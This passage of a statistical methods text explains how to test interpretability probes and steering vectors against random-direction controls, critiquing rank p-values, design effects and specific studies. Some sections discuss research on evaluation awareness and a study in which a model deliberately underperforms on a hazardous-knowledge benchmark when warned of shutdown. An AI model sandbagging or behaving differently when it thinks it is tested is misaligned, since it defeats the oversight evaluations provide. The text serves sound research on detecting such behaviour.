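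The smallest possible rank p-value with B random draws is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 draws, 0.01 for 99 and 0.001 for 999. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, the test is valid for any B, and the number of draws only sets its resolution. But with too few draws, a probe can beat every random direction and still not reach significance. The earlier probe for telling test prompts from deployment prompts scored 0.814, against 0.476 ± 0.102 for ten random directions. If ±0.102 is a standard deviation, all ten scored below 0.79, since no value in a sample of ten can be more than three standard deviations from the mean. Even so, the rank p-value is 1/11 = 0.091.

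She could get a smaller p-value by assuming that the scores of random directions are normally distributed. The probe's score is 3.3 standard deviations above their mean, which would give a p-value of about 0.006 after allowing for the small sample. The assumption is reasonable when the scores cluster around 0.5, but fails when a dominant coordinate pushes most of them towards 0 or 1. She wouldn't need it if she drew more random directions.

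Luo and colleagues began their steering study with 100 draws from each of three null families and planned to test at the 0.01 level after correcting for the three comparisons. The smallest corrected p-value they could get was 3/101 = 0.030, so no steering vector could have passed. They needed at least 299 draws per family and used 320, which lowered the minimum to 3/321 = 0.009. They reported this minimum for uniform and high-variance directions, which means that no draw from either family beat the real vector. The true probabilities could be far lower.

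A secondary analysis in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* could not have produced a significant result. With 10,000 bootstrap resamples per test, the smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001, but correcting for 1,300 tests put the strictest threshold at 0.00004. Reaching that threshold would have required about 26,000 resamples per test. The paper therefore does not treat the lack of significant results as evidence of no effect.

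When the researcher is only reading activations, testing extra directions takes very little compute. She has already stored the activations of the 200 statements, so she can score 1,000 directions with a single matrix multiplication, followed by 1,000 quick fits if she wants log losses. Steering takes more compute because the model has to process or generate text again for every direction, which is probably why steering studies often use so few. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) steered models along probes for emotional states, such as happiness and boredom, and measured how the models' ratings of their own states changed. It repeated this with 20 random directions in two of its eight models. Four of the eight probe effects in these two models were larger than all 20 random effects, the strongest result that 20 draws can give. If the probes were no different from random directions,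 the expected number of probe effects this large would be 0.4.

The rank p-value has an advantage when the test points are related to each other. All the directions are tested on the same statements, so the probability of 1/21 still holds even if the test set is odd or repetitive.

However, the test is conditional on those statements, so a small p-value does not show that the probe has a lower loss on new ones. Suppose random directions at chance all have average losses within 0.01 of 0.693. Suppose the probe's true average loss is also 0.693, but it makes confident predictions, so its loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 across statements. Its measured average over 200 statements then has a standard error of 0.5/√200 = 0.035, which gives it a 39% chance of falling below 0.683 and beating every random direction. The small p-value would correctly indicate that the probe is not a typical random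 direction, even though its true average loss is no better than chance.

### Averaging and resampling

Another option is to keep the paired test but replace the single random direction with an average. For each statement, the researcher averages the losses of many random directions and subtracts the probe's loss:

Dᵢ = (average random loss on i) − (probe's loss on i).

A signed-rank or t-test on these 200 differences no longer depends on one lucky or unlucky draw.

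She has to average the losses, not the predictions. If one random direction gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.5, which has a loss of 0.693. This is the loss of an ensemble, which is never higher than the average loss of its members and is usually lower. Averaging the directions produces another single direction.

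A significant result on this test supports the claim that the probe beats the average random direction, which is weaker than the claim that it beats nearly all of them. Even a random direction picked at the start and called the "probe" would beat the average about half the time, and with enough statements the test would detect the difference.

Heidari and colleagues averaged their random baseline over several seeds and also reported the maximum across seeds as a conservative upper baseline. How conservative the maximum is depends on the number of seeds. A probe that beats all B random draws gets the smallest p-value the rank test can give, 1/(B + 1). A probe no better than random would therefore beat the maximum of five draws one time in six, and the maximum of 19 draws one time in 20.

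To account for both kinds of luck, the researcher can put the losses in a table with a row for each statement and a column for each random direction, and subtract the probe's loss from every entry in its row. The average of the whole table has a variance of

σ_S²/n + σ_R²/B + σ_E²/(nB),

where σ_S measures how much the advantage varies between statements, σ_R how much the random directions differ in true average loss, and σ_E the remaining variation. With σ_S = 0.5, σ_R = 0.05 and σ_E = 0.3, testing 200 statements against one random direction gives a standard error of 0.065. Using 100 times as many statements lowers it only to 0.050. Keeping the original 200 statements and using 20 random directions lowers it to 0.037.

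She doesn't have to estimate the three terms separately. She can use a bootstrap instead, drawing 200 rows and B columns with replacement, recomputing the average, and repeating this several thousand times. The interval reflects uncertainty about both statements and directions. If she wants to claim that the probe beats 95% of random directions on new statements, she can resample the rows and each time recompute the share of directions the probe beats.

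| Procedure | Chance it accounts for | What a clear result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test against one random direction | Statements | The probe beats that direction |
| Rank among many random directions | Directions | The probe does unusually well for a random direction on these statements |
| Paired test against the average random loss | Statements | The probe beats the average random direction |
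| Bootstrap over rows and columns | Both | The probe beats the average random direction, or a stated share of them |

### The design effect

Every row of that table that accounts for chance in the statements assumes the statements are independent. Suppose the researcher scores 20 tokens in each of 100 prompts instead of one token per statement, giving her 2,000 test points. But tokens in the same prompt share a topic and a label, and attention copies information between them, so if the probe beats the random direction on one token, it will probably beat it on the next.

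Let each prompt have m tokens whose paired differences have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The sum of the m differences has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The first factor is the variance for independent tokens. The second, called the design effect, is the amount by which dependence inflates it. With 20 tokens per prompt and ρ = 0.3, it is

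1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7.

The 2,000 tokens therefore carry as much information about the average difference as 2,000/6.7 ≈ 300 independent tokens. If the researcher calculated z = 3.5 by treating all 2,000 as independent, the corrected value is 3.5/√6.7 = 1.35, and the one-sided p-value rises from 0.0002 to 0.09. A test with a nominal level of 5% that ignored the dependence would produce false positives 26% of the time.

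Scoring more tokens from the same prompts barely helps. With 200 tokens per prompt, she would have 20,000 test points, equivalent to about 330 independent ones, and more tokens could never raise that number above 100/0.3 ≈ 333. Using 200 prompts instead of 100, with 20 tokens each, would raise it to about 600.

The relevant ρ is the correlation between paired differences, not between activations or losses. If a prompt is hard for both directions, subtraction removes the shared difficulty and can make ρ smaller. Dividing the variance of the prompt averages by σ²/m, the variance expected for independent tokens, gives an estimate of the design effect. For example, if the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, averages of 20 independent differences would have a standard deviation of 0.112. If the observed averages have a standard deviation of 0.289, the design effect is (0.289/0.112)²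 ≈ 6.7.

It is easier to average the differences within each prompt and test the 100 averages. A test of the mean then gives the same z of 1.35 without estimating ρ. Averaging also tends to make lopsided differences more symmetric, which suits the signed-rank test. In a sign-flip test, she can keep the individual tokens as long as she flips all the signs in a prompt together.

### Paraphrases, layers and folds

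Paraphrases usually depend on each other even more strongly than tokens do. If the 200 test statements were 50 statements in four wordings each, with ρ = 0.8, the design effect would be 3.4, and the 200 would carry about as much information as 59 independent statements. Repeated human judgments have the same problem. *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* warns that many judgments of one pair, combined into a single margin, don't count as that many independent signs.

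Counting each layer as a separate test point can accidentally inflate the sample. Scoring 200 statements at 32 layers gives 6,400 paired differences, but each layer only adds to the residual stream it receives, so neighbouring layers hold much the same vector. If the differences for one statement had a correlation of 0.8 across layers, the 6,400 would carry about as much information as 250 independent differences. Beating the random baseline at 30 layers in a row therefore doesn't count as passing 30 independent tests. To get one difference per statement, the researcher can choose one layer in advance or average over layers. If she picks the best layer after seeing the results, she needs to correct for having compared many layers.

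Ten-fold cross-validation splits the data into ten folds and trains ten probes, each on nine folds, with the remaining fold used for testing. Any two of the training sets share eight ninths of their statements, so the probes are very similar, and each statement used to test one probe is also used to train the other nine. The ten scores are therefore not independent. A common approximate correction for a t-test replaces the factor 1/10 in the variance of the mean with 1/10 + 1/9, where 1/9 is the ratio of test to training data. This makes the standard error about 1.45 times as large.

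Related items also need to stay in the same fold. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) studied models listing as many animals as they could, and used probes to predict when a model was about to switch from one category, such as farm animals, to another. They arranged the five folds so that no category appeared in both training and test data, which made it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising particular kinds of animal.

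Retraining a probe with a new random seed may not add an independent test point. Difference in means has no randomness, and logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single best solution, so every seed gives the same direction apart from small numerical errors.

### The units that recent studies chose

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* has the most explicit rule, which counts each prompt cluster as one unit. A cluster is a distinct prompt with its paraphrases and all the answers generated from it. One set of 195 prompts contained only 75 clusters. In another experiment, 5,200 generated answers came from just eight questions. Even if answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.1, the 5,200 answers would provide only about as much information as 79 independent ones.

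The choice between prompts and clusters affected one of the paper's results. Preventing fine-tuning from changing certain weight directions lowered a measure of broad misalignment by 0.541 when each prompt counted as a test point, with a one-sided p-value of 0.033. When each cluster counted as one test point, the reduction was larger, at 0.647, but the p-value was 0.052. The estimates differ because the clusters vary in size and the second analysis weights them equally.

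Treating related points as independent can also create false evidence that an effect is absent. In the same paper, a test of whether misalignment could be removed separately from a related ability found a difference close to zero. The interval for that difference lay within a range set in advance as negligible when it was computed over individual prompts, but extended outside that range when it was computed over clusters. The paper therefore withdrew its claim of equivalence and reported only a failure to find a difference.

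Leckie and colleagues generated 100 lists per model, one for each random seed. They state that every significance test treated the seed as the unit, and most did. To compare activations before switching with activations within a category, they took one difference per seed and tested the 100 differences. But to compare steering with a random direction, they pooled the individual switches from all the lists and used Fisher's exact test, which treats each switch as independent. Gemma-2-9B named about 36 animals per list, so this test had roughly 3,500 observations per condition instead of 100. The switches within a list are clearly related, and in one steered example the model kept returning to the same few farm animals.

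The largest effects would still be significant if each list counted as a single yes-or-no observation. At one layer, steering raised Gemma's switching rate from 0.29 to 0.70, which would be a gap of about six standard errors under that stricter count. The smaller effects at other layers are less certain, because the study determines significance at each layer from the pooled counts.

A whole dataset can also be the unit. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) compared seven pretrained models for classifying time series, such as sensor recordings, with copies that had random weights. They averaged the random copies' accuracy over five seeds, then averaged both sets of scores over four classifiers. This left one pair of scores per dataset for each model, and they ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on each model's 26 or 27 pairs.

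Pretraining improved average accuracy for all seven models, by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. Three of the seven p-values were below 0.05 before correction, and only one was afterward. Pooling all 183 pairs gave p < 0.001, but Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim treat this result as secondary because the same datasets recur across the models. If the differences for one dataset had a correlation of 0.5 across the seven models, the 183 pairs would provide about as much information as 46 independent pairs. The draw of random weights mattered much less here, since average accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 0.5 points across seeds.

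Some studies keep all the observations and model the dependence between them. Martorell and Bianchi collected 8,000 responses from eight models, with 100 ten-turn conversations per model. They used the same 100 topics for every model, so even the 800 conversations were not fully independent. Their regression gives each topic its own baseline, and each conversation its own baseline and trend over the turns. For other statistics, they used a bootstrap that resamples whole topics. This approach uses more of the data than averaging does, but it relies on the statistical model describing the dependence correctly.

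*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* predicts upcoming events from many positions in each story. It keeps all positions from a story in the same data split, gives every story the same total weight and resamples whole stories. The test set had 825 positions from 100 stories for predicting the next event in one model's stories, but only six positions from five stories for predicting the most distant events in another model's stories. With those six positions, the 95% interval for the probe's gain over the baseline ran from 0.001 to 0.556.

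The right unit depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. If her 200 statements cover 50 cities, with four statements each and ρ = 0.3, they count as about 105 independent statements for a claim about new cities. If she wants to claim that the probe detects truth on new topics, the unit is the topic, and she has only one, however many cities she adds. A one-sided signed-rank test needs at least five topics to reach significance at the 5% level, and with exactly five, the probe must be ahead on all of them.

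## What published comparisons found

Searches have found no published study that uses a paired one-sided Wilcoxon test to compare a probe direction with a random direction. Researchers who use random directions usually report the two scores side by side, rank the probe among many random draws or run a t-test. In the closest study, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) used signed-rank tests to compare probes on selected neurons with probes on random neurons. Several recent comparisons concern evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

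### Reading evaluation awareness

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained difference-in-means probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their main probe from 203 entries, each pairing a question such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" with a yes or no answer. To score a new prompt, they averaged the projections of all its token activations onto the probe direction. They then tried to separate test prompts from real requests in the Situational Awareness Dataset benchmark.

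| Score used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random control probes | 0.517 |

Nguyen and colleagues report p < 0.0001 for the probe's lead over the baselines but don't name the test in the text or appendix. The p-value probably reflects variation among prompts, not among random directions. Their validation data include 400 prompts from this benchmark. If half are tests, the gap between 0.816 and 0.517 is about eight standard errors, so any reasonable test over prompts would give a p-value this small. Ranking the probe against random directions would take at least 10,000 of them to give a p-value below 0.0001, and it would make no sense for the prompt-length baseline, which gives each prompt one fixed score.

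The random probes came from a normal distribution that matched the trained probe's "statistics", presumably the mean m and standard deviation s of its weights. Their directions are almost uniformly random, because the shared mean gives a random probe an expected cosine of only about m²/(m² + s²) with the trained one, or 0.01 if m is a tenth of s. The paper doesn't give the number of draws, so the 0.517 score is hard to interpret. An average over many draws had to be close to 0.5 by symmetry, and it would hide how widely the scores varied. If the score came from a single draw, another draw might have scored quite differently. Prompt length and special characters are more informative baselines, because each tests a specific alternative explanation.

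The 0.816 is probably slightly too high, since Nguyen and colleagues picked the best of 80 layers on the same benchmark and ran the random probes only at that layer. If the random probes had also been scored at their best of 80 layers, with sampling noise as the only source of variation, that score would typically be about 0.57. This is still far below 0.816, so the choice of layer doesn't undermine the result.

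A random control would have been more useful in their next experiment, which had none. They applied the probe to four datasets designed to test models for deception, and it classified 100% of the prompts in one of them, about insider trading, as tests. But the 1,494 prompts in that dataset are versions of one scenario, so their activations may lie close together. If they do, a random direction would probably put nearly all of them on the same side of a threshold, and could easily score close to 100% or close to 0%. The probe did put ordinary instructions from a comparison dataset on the other side, so it doesn't classify everything as a test, but a random direction might sometimes separate the two datasets too.

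The choice of test prompts can matter more than the choice of random control. The LessWrong post *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* describes a difference-in-means direction with an AUROC of about 0.99 on held-out questions with the same framings as the training data, though differences in format could explain that score. On new framings with matched formats, the AUROC was about 0.81. This is 0.17 above the post's null band of about 0.64, which was built from random directions, prompt length and format features, and 0.31 above chance.

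### Predicting what the model says

Heidari and colleagues' random probes scored near 0.5 at separating test prompts from real ones. The comparison came out differently when the researchers examined whether a prompt's probe score predicts how strongly the model's output mentions being tested.

One published comparison used 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, with three outputs generated for each. GPT-5.4 scored every output from 0 (no sign of test awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it thinks someone is testing it). The rank correlation between this score and the probe's score was computed at every layer, and the calculation was repeated for random directions with ten seeds. The baseline was the highest correlation from a random direction.

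The probe's best correlation exceeded the baseline's peak in only two of the six models, Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124). If the probe were another random draw, it would have a 1/11 chance of ranking first out of 11 in any one model, and about a 10% chance of doing so in at least two of six, so these two successes are weak evidence.

Correlations below 0.19 look negligible by themselves, but that is partly because the models rarely mention tests. Suppose that a share q of the outputs get a positive score, and that nearly all of those scores are 1. The size of the rank correlation ρ then depends on the AUROC A for picking out those outputs:

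ρ = (2A − 1) × √(3q(1 − q)).

In Qwen3-32B, 5.3% of outputs had a positive score, so even a perfect probe could not achieve a correlation above 0.39. The observed correlation of 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, which most researchers would consider worth reporting. In Nemotron3-49B, only about 5 of the 3,000 outputs had a positive score, which caps the correlation at 0.07.

The random baseline makes the finding look weak. In Qwen3-32B, its peak of 0.134 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67. This peak and the probe's are each the best over many layers, and the random peak is also the best over ten seeds. The mix of prompts in MASK may also help explain why random directions did so well. MASK contains six kinds of prompt, and the uncertain mentions of testing that Heidari and colleagues print all come from one kind, in which a user questions an earlier answer. Any direction that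 happens to separate those prompts from the rest would predict mentions of testing to some extent.

They repeated the analysis with a looser scoring prompt on a scale of 0 to 100. With this prompt, 57–67% of outputs from the fine-tuned Olmo models received positive scores, so the rarity of positive scores no longer limited the correlation. The best correlation across the four reasoning models was still only 0.17, and the probe's results closely tracked those of the random directions. This isn't quite independent confirmation, because the looser prompt mostly measured something else. Of 80 sampled outputs that scored at least 75 with the looser prompt and 0 with the stricter one, only four explicitly referred to an evaluation.

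### Random neurons and the signed-rank test

Antverg and Belinkov studied neurons, the individual coordinates of an activation, in the multilingual models M-BERT and XLM-R. They wanted to know which of the 768 neurons carry grammatical information, such as tense or gender. Three methods ranked the neurons by importance:

- **Linear:** the size of each neuron's weights in a linear probe.
- **Gaussian:** a step-by-step search for the neurons that most help a classifier based on normal distributions.
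- **Probeless:** the difference between the class means at each neuron, with no probe involved.

They then trained linear and Gaussian classifiers on the top-ranked neurons alone, and compared each ranking with its reverse and with a random ranking.

Nine languages, up to 13 grammatical attributes and three layers gave 156 configurations per model. A signed-rank test compared one pair of accuracies per configuration, at 10, 50 and 150 neurons. The test was one-sided, with the null hypothesis that one of the two combinations of classifier and ranking was better, rejected at p-values below 0.05. Both classifiers did significantly better with the top of each ranking than with random neurons, and significantly better with random neurons than with the bottom of a ranking.

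Like the truth-probe comparison, this is a paired one-sided Wilcoxon test against a random control, but each pair represents a whole configuration instead of an individual item. The 156 pairs are also not fully independent, because they come from 52 combinations of language and attribute at three layers each. If results for the same combination had a correlation of 0.5 across layers, the 156 pairs would carry about as much information as 78 independent ones.

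The control is also harder to beat than a random direction, because the researchers retrained the classifier on the random neurons. For example, if 768 coordinates have equal variance and a class gap of d' = 4 is spread evenly over them, a random direction typically has an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.46. The best direction within k randomly chosen neurons has d' = 4√(k/768), which gives an AUROC of 0.63 for 10 neurons, 0.76 for 50 and 0.89 for 150. A probe could therefore beat nearly every random direction and still score below a probe retrained on random neurons.

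The random ranking also showed that the usual way of judging rankings can confuse the quality of a ranking with the quality of its classifier. In nearly half of the configurations, every top-down ranking beat the random one, as expected. In many others, the Gaussian classifier was more accurate with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the linear classifier was with its own top-ranked neurons. Comparing only the two complete methods would have credited the Gaussian ranking for accuracy that came from the classifier. Antverg and Belinkov found that the Gaussian classifier had lower selectivity, which suggests that it was memorising words. In a third group of configurations, the Gaussian classifier performed so badly that the linear one beat it even with random neurons.

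They also compared overlap with chance. Two random sets of 100 neurons out of 768 share about 13 on average (100²/768). In the Probeless ranking, the top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and the top 100 in French had 70 in common.

### Why steering needs a control of the same length

Multiplying a probe direction by ten changes no AUROC, so the length of a random direction doesn't matter for reading. In steering, length determines the size of the push. The researcher replaces the activation h with

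h' = h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α its strength. A vector of 4,096 standard normal draws has a length of about 64. If the researcher forgot to normalise it and compared it with a probe direction of length 1, the random push would be 64 times as long.

A long push can change behaviour whatever its direction. Suppose it is perpendicular to h and r times as long. Later layers rescale the activations before they use them, and rescaling h' to the original length multiplies the original content by

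1/√(1 + r²).

This factor is 0.98 when r is 0.2, but 0.71 when r is 1. A smaller factor weakens everything the model reads from the activation, including information unrelated to the concept. Heidari and colleagues scaled their steering vectors to the average activation length. They used strengths of up to 1 for most models and 2.4 for one, which lowers the factor to 0.38. At larger strengths, Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty responses.

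The standard precaution is a norm-matched control, a random vector with the same length as the steering vector:

r_control = |v| × g/|g|,

where g is a vector of standard normal draws. The researcher adds it at the same layer, at the same token positions and with the same α. If both vectors change behaviour equally, the direction of v had no special role. Pushing the opposite way along v is another control with the right length. In the experiments of Heidari and colleagues, pushing three models towards the "evaluation" end raised the score for mentions of testing by as much as 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points, while pushing the other way had a smaller effect. That asymmetry is some evidence against pure disruption, although the score could hardly fall because it started near zero.

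### A push towards guessing

Nguyen and colleagues ran a steering experiment in which disruption could pass for success. They wanted to undo sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. On 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark about hazardous knowledge, Llama scored 58.6%. When the prompt warned that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent, it scored 15.6%. They measured how much of the loss each intervention reversed:

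recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6).

Steering with the probes recovered less than 5%, while steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%. The features related to deception, testing and multiple-choice answering were mostly among the best, but a feature for Japanese emoticons, included as an unrelated control, recovered 21.8%.

WMDP questions have four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. That counts as a recovery of (25 − 15.6)/43 = 21.9%, almost exactly the result for the emoticon feature, so a push that only scrambled the model's answers would look like a partial success. Even the best feature's 25% recovery corresponds to an accuracy of about 26.4%, which is within one standard error of guessing. Adding a few sentences to the prompt saying that the model was now in real use recovered 83%, or an accuracy of about 51%, which guessing can't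 explain.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that feature steering may only have added noise. The comparison with unrelated features was essential for revealing this possibility, though random vectors of the same length could also have revealed it. The failure of the probe vectors is also hard to interpret. They were normalised and applied at strengths of only 0.5 and 1, so the steering may have been too weak to have an effect.

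### One hundred random directions

*CogBias* has the clearest negative result for steering. Its probes distinguished prompts that encourage a bias from prompts that discourage it with an average accuracy of 97.8%, but its steering vectors did not do significantly better than 100 random directions of the same length. The eight comparisons, covering four families of bias in each of two models, used 50 test items and two-sample t-tests.

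The paper nevertheless describes the learned directions as consistently better. Its own table allows a check. The reductions in bias score were:

| Bias family and model | Learned | Random | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment, Llama | 0.121 | 0.111 | 0.010 | 4 |
| Judgment, Qwen | 0.120 | 0.123 | −0.003 | 2 |
| Information processing, Llama | 0.116 | 0.087 | 0.029 | 8 |
| Information processing, Qwen | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.017 | 6 |
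| Social, Llama | 0.118 | 0.100 | 0.018 | 7 |
| Social, Qwen | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.005 | 3 |
| Response, Llama | 0.130 | 0.145 | −0.015 | 5 |
| Response, Qwen | 0.120 | 0.122 | −0.002 | 1 |

The learned direction is ahead in five of the eight cases. If either direction were equally likely to lead in each case, the learned direction would be ahead in five or more 36% of the time. In a one-sided signed-rank test, the ranks of the three cases where it is behind sum to W⁻ = 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. Of the 256 possible sign patterns, 25 give a sum of 8 or less, so p = 0.098. This p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the eight cases share two models and may not be independent. The average lead in the table is 0.7 percentage points, but the text reports 1.6%.

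A second control in the paper supports the same conclusion. Directions learned for one family of bias worked almost as well on the other families, with an average reduction of 0.13 compared with 0.14 for the matching family. The researchers discuss the possibility that any sufficiently large disturbance lowers the bias score. In their preliminary tests, accuracy on ten very easy factual questions fell to zero at steering strengths of 1.0 and above. The comparison with random directions used a strength of 1.5, so the steered models may have been too damaged to show any bias in the usual sense.

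The reading results in *CogBias* hold up against this criticism, but the paper reports p < 0.001 for an early version of the probes, from tests with 50 shuffles of the labels. The smallest possible rank p-value with 50 shuffles is 1/51, or about 0.02, so the reported value must depend on an assumption about the distribution of the shuffled accuracies, probably that it is normal.

### Fewer random directions

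In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in 11 models. The probes had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97. Steering along the probe direction changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points. The paper reports this figure for Qwen2-7B in its introduction but for six models in its abstract.

They used two controls, a random direction and the part of it perpendicular to the probe direction, and normalised both. These controls are almost identical, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is already nearly perpendicular to the probe direction, and removing the small overlap hardly changes it. *CogBias* used the same pair, and its p-values for the two never differ by more than 0.08. A second independent random direction would be a better use of the computing time, since a single direction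 can have an effect of its own, as the one in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* did.

In Martorell and Bianchi's study of emotional states, four of the eight probe effects beat all 20 random directions. No single effect could be significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, and multiplying it by eight gives 0.38. The eight results are much stronger evidence when considered together. If they were independent and the probes were no better than random, four or more would beat all 20 random directions only about 3 times in 10,000. The results are unlikely to be fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern.

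### Removing directions

Ablation raises a different problem of matching. To remove a direction u of length 1, the researcher computes

h' = h − (h·u)u.

Removing a unit direction u from an activation h changes the activation by |h·u|, which depends on how much of h already lies along u. A random direction usually removes far less than a learned one does. Matching their norms doesn't correct for this, because both directions already have length 1.

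*Refit the Probe* (2026) has the largest set of random baselines among these studies. It compares removing one direction, or several at once, with 500 random removals at the same layer, using a one-sided rank p-value with a minimum of 1/501 ≈ 0.002. Its eight main tests cover two tasks, two models and two kinds of control. After a Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven and so on, all eight p-values were at most 0.02.

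This is enough to reconstruct the ranks roughly. The smallest p-value must be 1/501, because the next possible value, 2/501, is 0.032 when multiplied by eight. The largest is at most 0.02, so even in the weakest case, no more than nine of the 500 random removals did as much damage as the tested one. With only 100 random baselines, the smallest corrected p-value would have been 8/101, or about 0.08, so the same experiment could not have reached significance.

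The subtitle, *Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test*, warns against concluding that the model needs this direction. Beating 500 random removals shows that removing the direction hurts performance unusually much, but not that the model has no other copy of the information. The main title suggests training a new probe on the activations after the removal to check whether it can still read the concept.

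Cho and colleagues erased the directions that carry correctness and found that a probe's detection of correctness fell to chance. They concluded that the directions are necessary. The result shows that the erased directions held the information a linear probe could read, but it doesn't show whether the model used that information to answer.

Antverg and Belinkov found that ablation could not distinguish between their rankings. In most configurations, they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero with no effect on the output, whether they worked from the top of a ranking, from the bottom or in random order. When the model started to make errors, it mostly predicted common words such as "and" and "if". Nonsensical punctuation became the main error only after they set 600–700 neurons to zero.

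Shifting neurons towards the mean of another class worked much better than setting them to zero. In layer 2, shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender turned 37% of the predictions into the right word in the wrong form, compared with 0% when 50 neurons were set to zero. Shifting random neurons had little effect, and shifting those ranked highest by Probeless usually had the most. Part of this advantage comes from how the shift is calculated, because each neuron moves in proportion to the difference between the class means, and Probeless ranks the neurons with the largest differences first. For an attribute with two values, Probeless therefore produces the longest possible total shift for any number of neurons. A control that scaled the shift of random neurons up to the same total length would show how much of the effect comes from the choice of neurons.

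### Where the control changed the conclusion

| Study and question | Random control | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, reading | Number of draws not given | Not named | 0.816 against 0.517, p < 0.0001 |
| Heidari and colleagues, reading | Ten seeds | Spread over seeds | Above 0.7 against about 0.5 |
| Heidari and colleagues, predicting output | Ten seeds | Highest random value | Probe ahead in 2 of 6 models |
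| Antverg and Belinkov, reading | A random ranking of neurons | Signed-rank, 156 pairs | Selected neurons better, p < 0.05 |
| *CogBias*, steering | 100 directions of equal length | Two-sample t-test | No significant difference in 8 cases |
| Martorell and Bianchi, steering | 20 directions | Rank | 4 of 8 effects beat all 20 |
| *Refit the Probe*, ablation | 500 removals at the same layer | One-sided rank | All 8 tests significant |

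In the first two rows, the random control gave the result the researchers had good reason to expect. They were uncertain only about the spread of the random scores, which Heidari and colleagues alone report. A random control can still overturn a claim when the spread is wide, as when Roger's random probes averaged 75% accuracy on easy datasets.

The random-direction control made more difference where researchers could not have calculated the baseline in advance. Without it, the best correlation in Qwen3-32B would look like a modest success, and *CogBias* would have reported a bias reduction without showing that steering in almost any direction produces one. The type of random direction can also matter. In *SteerCheck*, the steering vector beat all the uniformly random directions but failed against those built from the same data with random signs.

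Random controls are therefore most valuable in steering, where they also take the most computation. Heidari and colleagues ran 3,374 steering experiments, and repeating each one with 20 random directions would have added more than 67,000. Running the random directions only at the layer and strength where the learned direction did best would take less computation, but it favours the learned direction, whose score at that setting is partly good luck. The researcher can remove this bias by choosing the setting on one half of the prompts and making the comparison on the other half.

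## How to read the p-value

In the eight-statement example, the one-sided signed-rank test gave p = 0.039. This means that if a difference of any size were equally likely to be positive or negative, and the signs were independent, there would be a 3.9% chance of the ranks in the probe's favour adding up to 31 or more. The calculation also assumes that the researcher chose the loss, the test and the random direction before seeing the results. Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value can be small simply because someone selected it for being small.

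A small p-value is a reason to doubt the test's assumptions as a whole, including the null hypothesis. If the researcher trusts the other assumptions, she can conclude that the differences between the probe and this particular random direction tend to favour the probe on statements like the ones she tested.

### Four misreadings

Even people who teach statistics often misread p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, people judged six false statements about a significant result. Every psychology student, 90% of research psychologists and 80% of methodology instructors accepted at least one as true.

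The p-value is calculated by assuming that the probe has no advantage, so p = 0.039 doesn't mean there is a 3.9% chance that the probe is useless. Suppose a lab trains probes for 100 concepts, and only ten are really better than random. If its test detects 80% of real advantages and has a 5% false-positive rate, it will find about eight of the ten good probes and wrongly pass about 4.5 of the other 90. More than a third of its significant results will then be false positives. If 50 of the 100 probes were good, the share would be about 6%. The lab can't tell from a p-value alone which situation it is in.

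A small p-value doesn't mean a large advantage. A probe that wins on ten out of ten statements gets p = 1/1,024, or about 0.001, but a probe that wins on only 51% of 10,000 statements can get the same p-value. In one survey covered by Lytsy and colleagues, about a third of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students believed a statistically significant result must be clinically important.

The p-value also doesn't show that the probe detects the intended concept. A probe that tracks length can beat a random direction too, and more data would only make its p-value smaller. To rule out such explanations, the researcher has to change the comparison, as Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*. Their probes separated programs that passed their tests from programs that failed. To check that the probes weren't just detecting coding style, they made small edits to programs,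 such as replacing < with <=, and compared edited programs that passed with edited programs that failed. One model's probe still had an AUROC of 0.67 on one set of problems and 0.69 on another. These scores are modest, but they are better evidence that the probe detects correctness than a tiny p-value from the original comparison would be.

A small p-value also does not prove that the model uses the direction. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied what happens when a user objects to a model's correct answer. They looked for a direction that separates cases where the model switches to a wrong answer from cases where it keeps the right one. Then they removed the direction at every layer and measured how often the model still switched.

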